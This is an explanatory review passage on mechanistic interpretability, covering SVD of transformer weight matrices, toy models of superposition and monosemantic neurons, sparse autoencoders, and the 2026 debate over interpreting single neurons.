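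Nobody could settle which labels were better, because no ground truth existed. Millidge and Black sometimes preferred GPT-3's answer to their own, and they could only spot-check its work. Small changes to the prompt also had a large effect on GPT-3's labels. If the prompt included an example about fire, GPT-3 would find fire everywhere. Both methods found the rise with depth, so that trend is more credible than any particular percentage.

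### What the random matrices rule out

As a control, Millidge and Black applied the same steps to matrices of random numbers and found no clusters. This rules out the simplest objections, that the de-embedding matrix produces sensible lists from any direction or that people can find a theme in any fifteen words. Mixing the random lists with the real ones and labeling them blind would have been more informative, because it would have shown how often people and GPT-3 accept a meaningless list.

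The control cannot show that singular directions are special. A trained model's embeddings are organised by meaning, so words about law, for example, point in similar directions. If a head writes mainly into a well-organised part of the residual stream, many directions there might give readable lists, whether or not they are singular vectors. A stricter control would keep the 64-dimensional space a head writes to and replace the singular vectors with random, mutually perpendicular directions inside it. If their lists were just as readable, SVD would have found a readable space, but the singular vectors would be no more readable than other directions in it. The comparison also doesn't show that the model uses any of these directions on real text. Testing that requires an intervention.

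### Searching the weights and deleting a direction

Millidge and Black tried two applications. The first uses words to search the weights, converting a query such as a few fire-related words into a vector in the residual stream and finding the singular vectors with the highest cosine similarity to it. A search for fire found the expected direction, along with directions for ice and rain that had strongly negative similarities. The conversion loses information. Even a query made from a direction's own top tokens had a similarity of only about 0.5 to that direction, and they set the threshold for a match at 0.15.

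The second application deletes a direction by subtracting its term:

M′ = M − σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ

This is called a rank-one update because the subtracted matrix has a single term. Deleting the second term in the example above leaves the rows (6, 8) and (0, 0). The edit takes one subtraction, whereas ROME, an earlier method for editing facts in a model, requires an optimisation.

To test it, they gave GPT-2 medium a prompt that strongly suggested the word "fire" and deleted one direction of head 3 at a time. Deleting the fire direction lowered the log-probability of "fire" much more than deleting the others did, and deleting the ice direction raised it. Fire and ice must be separate directions in this test, which seems to conflict with the claim that they are opposite ends of one direction. The test is the post's best evidence that the model uses what the word lists describe, but it covers only one word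 in one head.

A single deletion rarely changed what the model did overall. Millidge and Black attributed this to redundancy, because many layers do similar processing at once and the others still push towards "fire" when one head stops. Backup heads had caused Wang and colleagues a related problem. One reader suggested removing every direction that writes "fire" and checking whether accuracy collapsed on sentences ending in that word, and Millidge and Black agreed this was a good experiment. Another reader proposed knocking out all the interpretable directions, or all the uninterpretable ones, but Millidge and Black suspected this would just scramble the network.

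The method also failed on QK matrices. Millidge and Black thought this was because QK matrices often handle syntax and position. An induction head, for example, can continue a repeated pattern whatever tokens it contains. The directions the head uses to find the right place need not resemble any particular words, so a list of tokens would look like nonsense.

### Objections from readers

One reader pointed out that singular vectors are not well defined when singular values are equal. For example, the matrix with rows (2, 0) and (0, 2) has two singular values of 2, and its singular vectors could be (1, 0) and (0, 1) or (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6). If (1, 0) meant fire and (0, 1) meant law, SVD could return two mixtures of fire and law instead, and tiny changes to the matrix would determine which ones. Adding 0.01 times the outer product of (0.6, 0.8) with itself would make that mixture the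 top singular vector. When singular values are close but not equal, a little noise in the weights can mix the vectors in the same way.

The post's original plot seemed to show many nearly equal values. Millidge and Black replied that the plot was misleading because it included the sudden drop to zero after the 64th value, which made the earlier values look flat. They replotted the first 64 values, which fell roughly exponentially with reasonable gaps between them. This rules out the worst case for the head they plotted, but it doesn't show how much noise the weights contain, so it's unclear how large the gaps need to be.

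The limit on the number of directions is harder to avoid. SVD cannot return more directions than the matrix's rank, and those directions are perpendicular, so it cannot recover a full set of features in superposition. With the pentagon of five features in two dimensions, it can return only two directions and must miss at least three features. Millidge and Black accepted this, but hoped that SVD would still recover a reasonable fraction of the features, or a useful average where a model packs similar ones close together. They said they were working on sparse coding, which can find more directions than there are dimensions. If SVD does average similar features, that would explain why so many of the lists are about broad themes. It would also mean that a readable direction is often a blend of the features a circuit uses.

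Another reader pointed out that latent semantic analysis, an old technique for searching documents, also produces readable clusters. It counts how often each word appears in each document and applies SVD to the resulting table. The reader was unsure whether this meant that readable directions are no sign of sophisticated processing, or that much of what people call understanding meaning comes down to simple statistics of this kind. The early layers of GPT-2, where Millidge and Black saw loose "association clusters" such as words from sports articles, might resemble such a table most. Either way, a clear word list alone is weak evidence of how a model computes, and the deletion experiment, though small, is stronger evidence.

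Conjecture's own research on polytopes, regions of activation space within which a network behaves linearly, raised a further objection. It suggested that the size of an activation matters as well as its direction, which fits badly with the idea that directions have fixed meanings. Millidge and Black conceded the conflict and said they were trying several perspectives without being committed to one. They also defended the linear assumption for transformers in particular, since layers read from and write to the residual stream through linear maps, apart from some rescaling.

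### Singular directions after 2022

Later work provided more of the interventions that the post lacked. In *Beyond Components*, Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025) used singular directions to split the name-choosing circuit's heads into smaller parts. They trained a mask that scales each direction of every head and MLP layer in GPT-2 small, with a penalty for keeping directions. On the name task, the model kept about 9% of its directions and matched the full model's answer 77% of the time. On a task about comparing numbers, it kept 5% but matched the full model only 33% of the time. The masks reproduced the model's output much better than keeping the directions with the largest singular values did.

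In head 9.6, one of the Name Movers, the first direction responds to the start of the text and the seventh separates names from actions. The 28th responds to names, often more strongly at their first mention. Ahmad and colleagues also flipped the model's choice between "he" and "she" with perfect accuracy by changing the strength of particular directions, a much larger effect than Millidge and Black got by deleting the fire direction. Ahmad and colleagues cautioned that they had not established what each direction causes in the model as a whole.

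Singular vectors also turned out to be useful for QK matrices once researchers stopped translating them into words. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, split the attention score between two tokens into one contribution per pair of singular vectors:

x_iᵀ W_QK x_j = Σ_k (x_iᵀu_k) σ_k (v_kᵀx_j)

A contribution is large only if the current token has a component along u_k and the earlier token has a component along v_k. In the heads that the small open model Pythia-160M uses for the name task, one to four contributions were typically enough to account for the attention. This sparsity disappeared when Franco and colleagues randomly rotated the singular vectors but kept the singular values. This is a much stricter control than using a random matrix, and it indicates that the singular directions themselves matter, at least for attention.

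They could confirm the match between singular vectors and features only in a toy network, where the features are known. The match was close when the head had enough dimensions for the features it needed. When it had too few, some features shared a direction, which is consistent with the objection about superposition.

In Pythia, the largest contributions to attention often came from some of the smallest singular values. This casts doubt on Millidge and Black's decision to examine only the top of each list, which they justified on the grounds that the largest terms change the input most. Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024), in *Small Singular Values Matter*, found further evidence against this approach by deleting a tenth of the singular values at a time. Deleting the largest tenth always did the most damage, but in the MLP matrices of a larger Pythia model, deleting the smallest tenth hurt predictions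 more than deleting a tenth from the middle. In BERT, an older language model, deleting the smallest tenth before fine-tuning on a question-answering task made little difference, but deleting it afterwards sharply reduced accuracy. Since developers often use fine-tuning to make a model safer, a safety check limited to the top directions could miss what the fine-tuning changed.

The word lists are also a poor guide to what early layers do. In *Finding Usable Weight Mechanisms with Tiled SVD*, Manvi and Tajreen (2026) added write directions to the residual stream of Gemma-2-2B, a 26-layer model, and compared the change in logits with the scores from the de-embedding matrix. For MLP directions, the rank correlation was about zero in the first six layers and 0.91 in the last. Later layers transform what early layers write, so a clear word list from an early layer may have little to do with the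 direction's effect on the output. This may also be why both of Millidge and Black's labelling methods found more readable directions in late layers.

Manvi and Tajreen also measured the share of a layer's output on ordinary text that lies along each direction. For the MLP output matrix of layer 12, directions from the whole matrix averaged 1.5% each. Decomposing blocks of the matrix's columns separately raised the average to 12.2%, but the averages exaggerate the advantage. Directions from the whole matrix are perpendicular, so their shares add up, and the 36 directions implied by the default settings would cover about half of the output. Directions from different blocks can overlap, and here they must overlap heavily because 36 shares of 12.2% total far more than 100%.

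Min Xue and Artur Andrzejak also used the idea in a 2026 ICML paper, *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers*. They treat each SVD term of an MLP matrix as a detector, which responds to a pattern in the input, coupled to an effector, which writes the result. They measured how much each pair contributes directly to GPT-2's predictions, and found the dominant pairs orders of magnitude faster than methods that train a second network, such as sparse autoencoders. Their method is faster because it skips that training, but SVD can still find only a limited number of directions. Arora and colleagues' result suggests that ordinary neurons, which also need no extra training, may be a good enough basis for circuits without SVD.

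An MLP layer is harder to interpret from its weights than an OV matrix because a nonlinear function sits between its two matrices. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2025), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, removed that function. Their layers multiply two linear functions of the input x, so the output along any chosen direction is xᵀQx for some matrix Q. Decomposing Q expresses this output exactly as a sum of terms λᵢ(vᵢᵀx)². In networks that classify handwritten digits, the top directions from separate training runs had cosine similarities of 0.8 to 0.9.

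They also checked their method against a known answer. A public challenge had asked researchers to work out the hidden rule behind an image classifier, which was whether an image resembled a particular "1" or its negative. Pearce and colleagues trained a bilinear network on the same task and recovered the rule from a single direction in its weights. Millidge and Black had no comparable check. Pearce and colleagues' method works only on models with bilinear layers, although these perform nearly as well as standard layers. For language models, they still relied on sparse autoencoders for the features, then used the weights to trace a small circuit that reverses the sentiment of the next word after "not".

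Researchers at Goodfire also split up weights, but without SVD. Their method, a form of parameter decomposition, learns which parts of the weights it can remove without changing the output on a given input, so the parts do not have to be perpendicular. In 2026 they reported highly interpretable parts in a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, about a fifth the size of GPT-2 medium.

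## Toy models of how features share neurons

SVD returns perpendicular directions, but a network with more features than dimensions cannot keep all of its features perpendicular. Elhage and colleagues had found that their toy networks often divided features into small groups, such as opposite pairs or triangles, and placed each group at right angles to the others, an arrangement called a tegum product. Adam Jermyn offered an explanation for why a network would group its features this way in *Toy Models and Tegum Products* (4 November 2022).

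### Many mild overlaps or fewer strong ones

Suppose a network has to fit n equally important features into d dimensions. Each pair of features adds ℓ(ε) to the loss, where ε is the cosine of the angle between their directions, and perpendicular pairs add nothing. If the network divides the space into k perpendicular subspaces, each has d/k dimensions and holds n/k features. A subspace then contains about (n/k)²/2 pairs, and there are k subspaces, so n²/(2k) pairs overlap in total:

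L ≈ n²ℓ(ε) / (2k)

Doubling k halves the number of overlapping pairs, but it also leaves fewer dimensions for the features in each subspace, so ε grows roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of dimensions. In the comments, Neel Nanda gave the example of a network that places 1,000 features either across all 100 dimensions or in two groups of 500 with 50 dimensions each. The totals below are calculated as if every overlapping pair had the typical overlap of random directions.

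| | One group | Two groups |
|---|---|---|
| Overlapping pairs | 500,000 | 250,000 |
| Typical overlap ε | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Total loss if ℓ(ε) = ε | 50,000 | 35,000 |
| Total loss if ℓ(ε) = ε² | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Total loss if ℓ(ε) = ε⁴ | 50 | 100 |

The two arrangements do equally well under a squared penalty. A gentler penalty favours splitting, because it depends mostly on how many pairs overlap at all. A steeper penalty favours a single large space, because a few strong overlaps add more to it than many faint ones. Jermyn expressed the steepness as an exponent α, which is 1, 2 and 4 in the last three rows.

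Jermyn's original post also derived a formula for the best number of subspaces, k = n·e^(α/(2−α)). The commenter Aryan Bhatt noticed that this number rises with α, which contradicts the post's argument that a steep penalty calls for fewer subspaces. For any α between 0 and 2, the formula also gives more subspaces than there are features, which is impossible. Jermyn traced the problem to the estimate of ε, which came from a theorem about packing nearly perpendicular vectors and left out a cubic term. Without that term, the estimate understates how fast overlaps grow once a subspace gets crowded.

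With the term restored, none of the original algebra for finding the optimum still applied, so Jermyn solved the problem numerically for 100,000 features in 10,000 dimensions. The explanation still held, but the best number of subspaces now fell as α rose, and a single space became the best choice a little above α = 2.

It also fits Elhage and colleagues' observation that the subspaces grew larger as features became sparser. When features are very sparse, usually only one is present, and a negative bias can remove the faint false signals it produces on the others. Only signals from the strongest overlaps get past the bias, so the network does best by reducing those overlaps. When features are dense, every pair interferes at once and the average overlap matters more, which favours many small subspaces.

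Nanda remained unsure that splitting is the best way to make many pairs perpendicular. For instance, eight vectors spaced evenly around a circle include eight perpendicular pairs without dividing into separate subspaces. Jermyn compared two ways of packing the 1,000 features in the example. Two separate groups give 250,000 perpendicular pairs, while ten overlapping sets of 100 mutually perpendicular vectors give only about 50,000. Both agreed that some other arrangement might do better.

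### Equal loss, different neurons

Jermyn's argument concerns directions, and leaves open whether single neurons line up with them. Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, took up that question the same month. They generated lists of 512 numbers, one per feature. Each number was zero 63 times out of 64 and otherwise random between 0 and 1, so about eight features were present at a time. A fixed random matrix squeezed each list f into a vector x of 64 numbers, and the network had to recover f:

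h = ReLU(L₁x + b)  and  y = L₂h

The hidden layer h had 1,024 neurons, and training minimised the squared error between y and f. The compression happened before the network received its input, so the researchers could change the number of neurons without changing anything else. In Elhage and colleagues' simplest network, the hidden layer was itself the bottleneck.

To measure how monosemantic a neuron was, they switched on one feature at a time and divided the neuron's largest response by the sum of its responses to all 512. A neuron that responds with 0.8 to one feature and 0.2 to another scores 0.8. They counted a neuron as monosemantic if it scored above 0.999.

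They then trained copies of the network that differed only in learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. All reached the same loss, but higher learning rates produced far more monosemantic neurons. At the highest rate, 503 of the 512 features had exactly one monosemantic neuron, five had two, and the remaining four had neurons that scored above 0.9. At low rates, many neurons responded to most of the features.

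These networks could perform well without polysemantic neurons. Training could produce either a monosemantic or a polysemantic solution, and the learning rate influenced which. Jermyn and colleagues weakly believed that no path of equally good networks connects the two, because the number of monosemantic neurons usually stopped changing once the loss had levelled off.

### Steering training with the bias

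The monosemantic neurons had moderately negative biases and the polysemantic ones had positive biases. A negative bias works as a threshold, keeping the neuron inactive until its input is strong enough to outweigh the bias. Jermyn and colleagues used this to steer training.

1. They shifted every bias to about −1 at the start. A neuron's typical input was then only about 0.125, so no neuron fired.
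2. A network in which nothing fires gets no gradient and cannot learn. They therefore applied a small weight decay to the biases alone, which slowly pulled them back towards zero.
3. As the thresholds came down, the strongest inputs began to make neurons fire, and ordinary training took over.
4. For the second half of training they switched the decay off, so that the final network would minimise the original loss.

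The method probably works because of step 3. While the threshold is high, a feature that lines up well with a neuron's weights can make it fire, but features that overlap with them only faintly mostly cannot, so the neuron specialises. Fast bias decay gives the network little time to learn at high thresholds, and Jermyn and colleagues found that it left more polysemantic neurons. With slow decay, networks became highly monosemantic even at low learning rates, with a comparable loss. The biases' starting value hardly mattered as long as it was below about −0.125.

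The standard way to get sparse activations is L1 regularisation, which adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute activations, λΣ|hᵢ|, to the loss. If λ is too large, the network does its task worse, and if λ is too small, the neurons stay polysemantic. Starting the biases at negative values did about as well as the best L1 setting on both task performance and monosemanticity. L1 regularisation changes which solutions are best, whereas the initial biases change which of several equally good solutions training reaches, so developers could use both.

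### What the monosemantic networks compute

Jermyn and colleagues knew the true features, so they could work out what these networks had learned. They switched on a single feature, varied its strength, and separated the contribution of the monosemantic neurons from that of the other neurons.

Most features each have one monosemantic neuron. That neuron outputs nothing until the feature's apparent strength reaches about 0.4, because a fainter signal is probably interference from other features. Above that, its output rises to slightly less than the apparent strength, to allow for the chance that the feature is absent.

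A single ReLU neuron's output can bend only once, so it fits strong signals imperfectly. Some features have a second neuron, which adds another bend at about 0.8. The combined output is zero until the first bend, rises steeply between the two, and closely follows the feature's true strength after the second. In a network whose features appeared a quarter as often, the bends moved down to about 0.3 and 0.6. Interference was less common, so a faint signal was more likely to be real.

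About 64 polysemantic neurons remain, and together they return a small fraction of every feature's strength, between 0.09 and 0.16. If a feature has strength 0.3, its own neuron does not fire, but the output is still around 0.04. This small output is useful because a faint signal is sometimes real, so the best guess is never exactly zero. A linear map that passes 512 features through 64 dimensions would be expected to return about this fraction, since 64/512 is 0.125. The 64-dimension limit also explains why there are so few of these neurons. Jermyn and colleagues counted 65 and could not explain the extra one.

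### Where the method stopped working

Real language models probably have more features than neurons, and the results for that case were less clear. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* claims in one place that the method does not increase the loss even with fewer neurons than features, but its own comparison shows a slightly higher loss at 256, 384 and 512 neurons. With more than 512 neurons, the monosemantic networks did better than the polysemantic ones, but adding neurons takes more computation. When Jermyn and colleagues tried to save computation by removing connections at random, the loss rose so much that ordinary, fully connected layers did better with the same amount of computation.

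The method also needs sparse features. Networks became more polysemantic once about 16 features were present at a time, and had almost no monosemantic neurons by about 128, twice the number of input dimensions. On a harder task, outputting the absolute value of each feature, a bias of −1 was not enough without a high learning rate or slower decay. More monosemantic networks had a lower loss on that task, so the two kinds of solution were no longer equally good.

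Jermyn and colleagues also could not work out how the most polysemantic networks did the original task, even though they knew every true feature and could inspect every weight. In a language model, researchers don't have a list of the true features to start from.

### From training a clean model to decomposing a trained one

The other route was to leave the model alone and search for its features afterwards. In December 2022, Sharkey, Braun and Millidge (2022), in *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, an interim report from Conjecture, tried this with a network much like Jermyn and colleagues':

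f = ReLU(Wx + b)  and  x′ = Df

Here x is a vector of activations from the model under study, f is a longer list of feature strengths, and each column of D is the direction of one feature. Jermyn and colleagues trained their network on the correct features, whereas a sparse autoencoder has to find them by minimising the squared error between x and x′ plus an L1 penalty on f. The penalty encourages it to represent each activation vector with only a few features.

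The Conjecture team first made artificial activations from twice as many known features as there were dimensions. To their slight surprise, the autoencoder recovered nearly all of the true directions, even with up to eight times as many features as it needed, provided the L1 penalty was within a roughly tenfold range. When the penalty was too small, the autoencoder could reconstruct the activations well with the wrong features, so a low reconstruction error did not show that it had found the right ones.

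They therefore looked for signs of success that they could check without knowing the true features. One was whether autoencoders of different sizes learned the same directions, since wrong solutions would be unlikely to match. On a small language model, the results looked so different from the artificial case that they could not tell whether they had found real features.

By October 2023, Anthropic had given up on the first route, training models without superposition. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), which Jermyn and Schiefer co-wrote, called this approach "fundamentally non-viable". The team had even trained models in which only one neuron could fire at a time, which rules out superposition, but the neurons were still polysemantic.

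They explained this with a small example. Four features, A to D, are equally common, never occur together, and each predict a different next token. The model has one neuron, which is either on or off. If the neuron fires only for A, the model is certain in a quarter of cases and guesses among three tokens in the rest, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. A polysemantic neuron that fires for both A and B gives a lower loss of ln 2, or about 0.69, because the model always guesses between two tokens.

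The example depends on cross-entropy, the loss used to train language models, which rewards a model for narrowing down the options. Jermyn and colleagues had used squared error, under which monosemantic and polysemantic neurons can do equally well. The equally good monosemantic solutions they found may therefore not exist in language models.

Bricken and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on 8 billion activation vectors from the 512-neuron MLP layer of a one-layer transformer. One neuron in that layer responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The autoencoders learned between 512 and 131,072 features, and the researchers judged most of those they examined to be interpretable. They avoided stronger search methods partly because these might find features that the model itself could not extract from the activations.

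### The later record of sparse autoencoders

As researchers used sparse autoencoders more widely, they found several problems, including how much the autoencoders leave out. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq (2024) estimated that a language model whose activations at one layer were replaced with a leading autoencoder's reconstruction predicted text only about as well as a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Papers had made this damage look small by reporting the increase in loss on a linear scale, although a rise from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0.

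Good scores can also be misleading. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, a 2025 paper, compared autoencoders trained on ordinary transformers with others trained on transformers with random weights. The usual quality measures were broadly similar for both, across model sizes and layers. A random transformer has learned nothing, so a high score on these measures is poor evidence that an autoencoder has found something the model learned.

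The assumption that a direction has one meaning is also in doubt. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, found one vector that made a language model perform four different tasks, depending on how strongly he added it to the activations. Two other vectors each steered the model to one task, but their sum steered it to a third, unrelated task. Hewitt did not test sparse autoencoders, and he trained these vectors to have such effects, so they may differ from the directions a model uses on ordinary text. They are still a clear case of the nonlinear representation that Conjecture worried about in 2022.

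Even a perfect list of features would not make the weights easy to read. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) points out that features in different layers communicate through the residual stream, which has too few dimensions to keep them all apart. As a result, two features that never occur together can appear to have a strong connection that does nothing useful.

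### The return to single neurons

In late 2026 several researchers argued that the field had given up on neurons too early. The best-known case is Nick Cammarata's October essay in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata, now at Goodfire, helped discover the InceptionV1 neuron that responds to both cats and cars. He now thinks superposition was the wrong explanation for that network's confusing neurons. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarised a report in MIT Technology Review, he believes the neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share.

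Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with later architectural improvements but the same size and training data. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, but in the new version 99–100% were. When he made the network smaller, its neurons covered broader concepts, such as all cars instead of one kind of car, and did not combine unrelated ones. This is compatible with Bricken and colleagues' example. Their four features predict four different tokens, so it makes no difference whether A shares a neuron with B or with C. If two features predict similar tokens, merging them harms the network's predictions less, so a network short of neurons would do better to merge those.

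Cammarata's evidence for language models is a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B. He counts each neuron's positive and negative activations separately and estimates that about 90% have one main function, 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% remain unexplained. Many apparent exceptions extend an earlier meaning. For example, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

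He acknowledges that the percentages depend on how many weak activations one counts and what one considers a single job. Jermyn and colleagues could set a threshold of 0.999 because they had made the features themselves, but no such standard exists for a language model. Chris Potts of Stanford dismissed the essay as little more than a hunch, *Media Monitor* reports, while Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model.

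Cammarata's colleagues Tigges, Kowal and others (2026) followed with measurements of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. Silencing the weakest 92.2% of its expert neurons on each token raised the loss by only 2.9%. Written descriptions of neurons also predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire on a passage, though this was an easy test because the comparison was with random text. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are polysemantic.

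A small percentage of neurons can still be a large number. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 models. Between the smallest and largest Gemma 3 models, the share of neurons needed on each token fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Someone who could interpret each neuron perfectly would still have to explain how hundreds of thousands of them work together.

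In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, research from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at both what makes a neuron fire and what it adds to the model's output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires on a prompt about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and on another about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The prompts have little to do with each other, but the neuron adds "John" in both cases. It would be polysemantic by Jermyn and colleagues' score, which is based only on inputs. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, most of which represent something related to the fact.

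*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* tested whether neurons are useful for safety. Steering models with neurons worked about as well as trained methods. Neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Results like these now matter more at Anthropic, whose interpretability team has moved away from decomposing whole models. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote in December that the team was putting more effort into work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

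Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the residual stream, where much more compression is needed, but not in the MLP neurons, because superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. Linsefors also notes that Goodfire's parameter decomposition found fewer active parts in the MLP layers than there are neurons. Turner and colleagues, writing in August, still treated neurons as polysemantic. The problem they describe with misleading connections would remain even if Linsefors is right, since neurons in different layers are connected through the residual stream.
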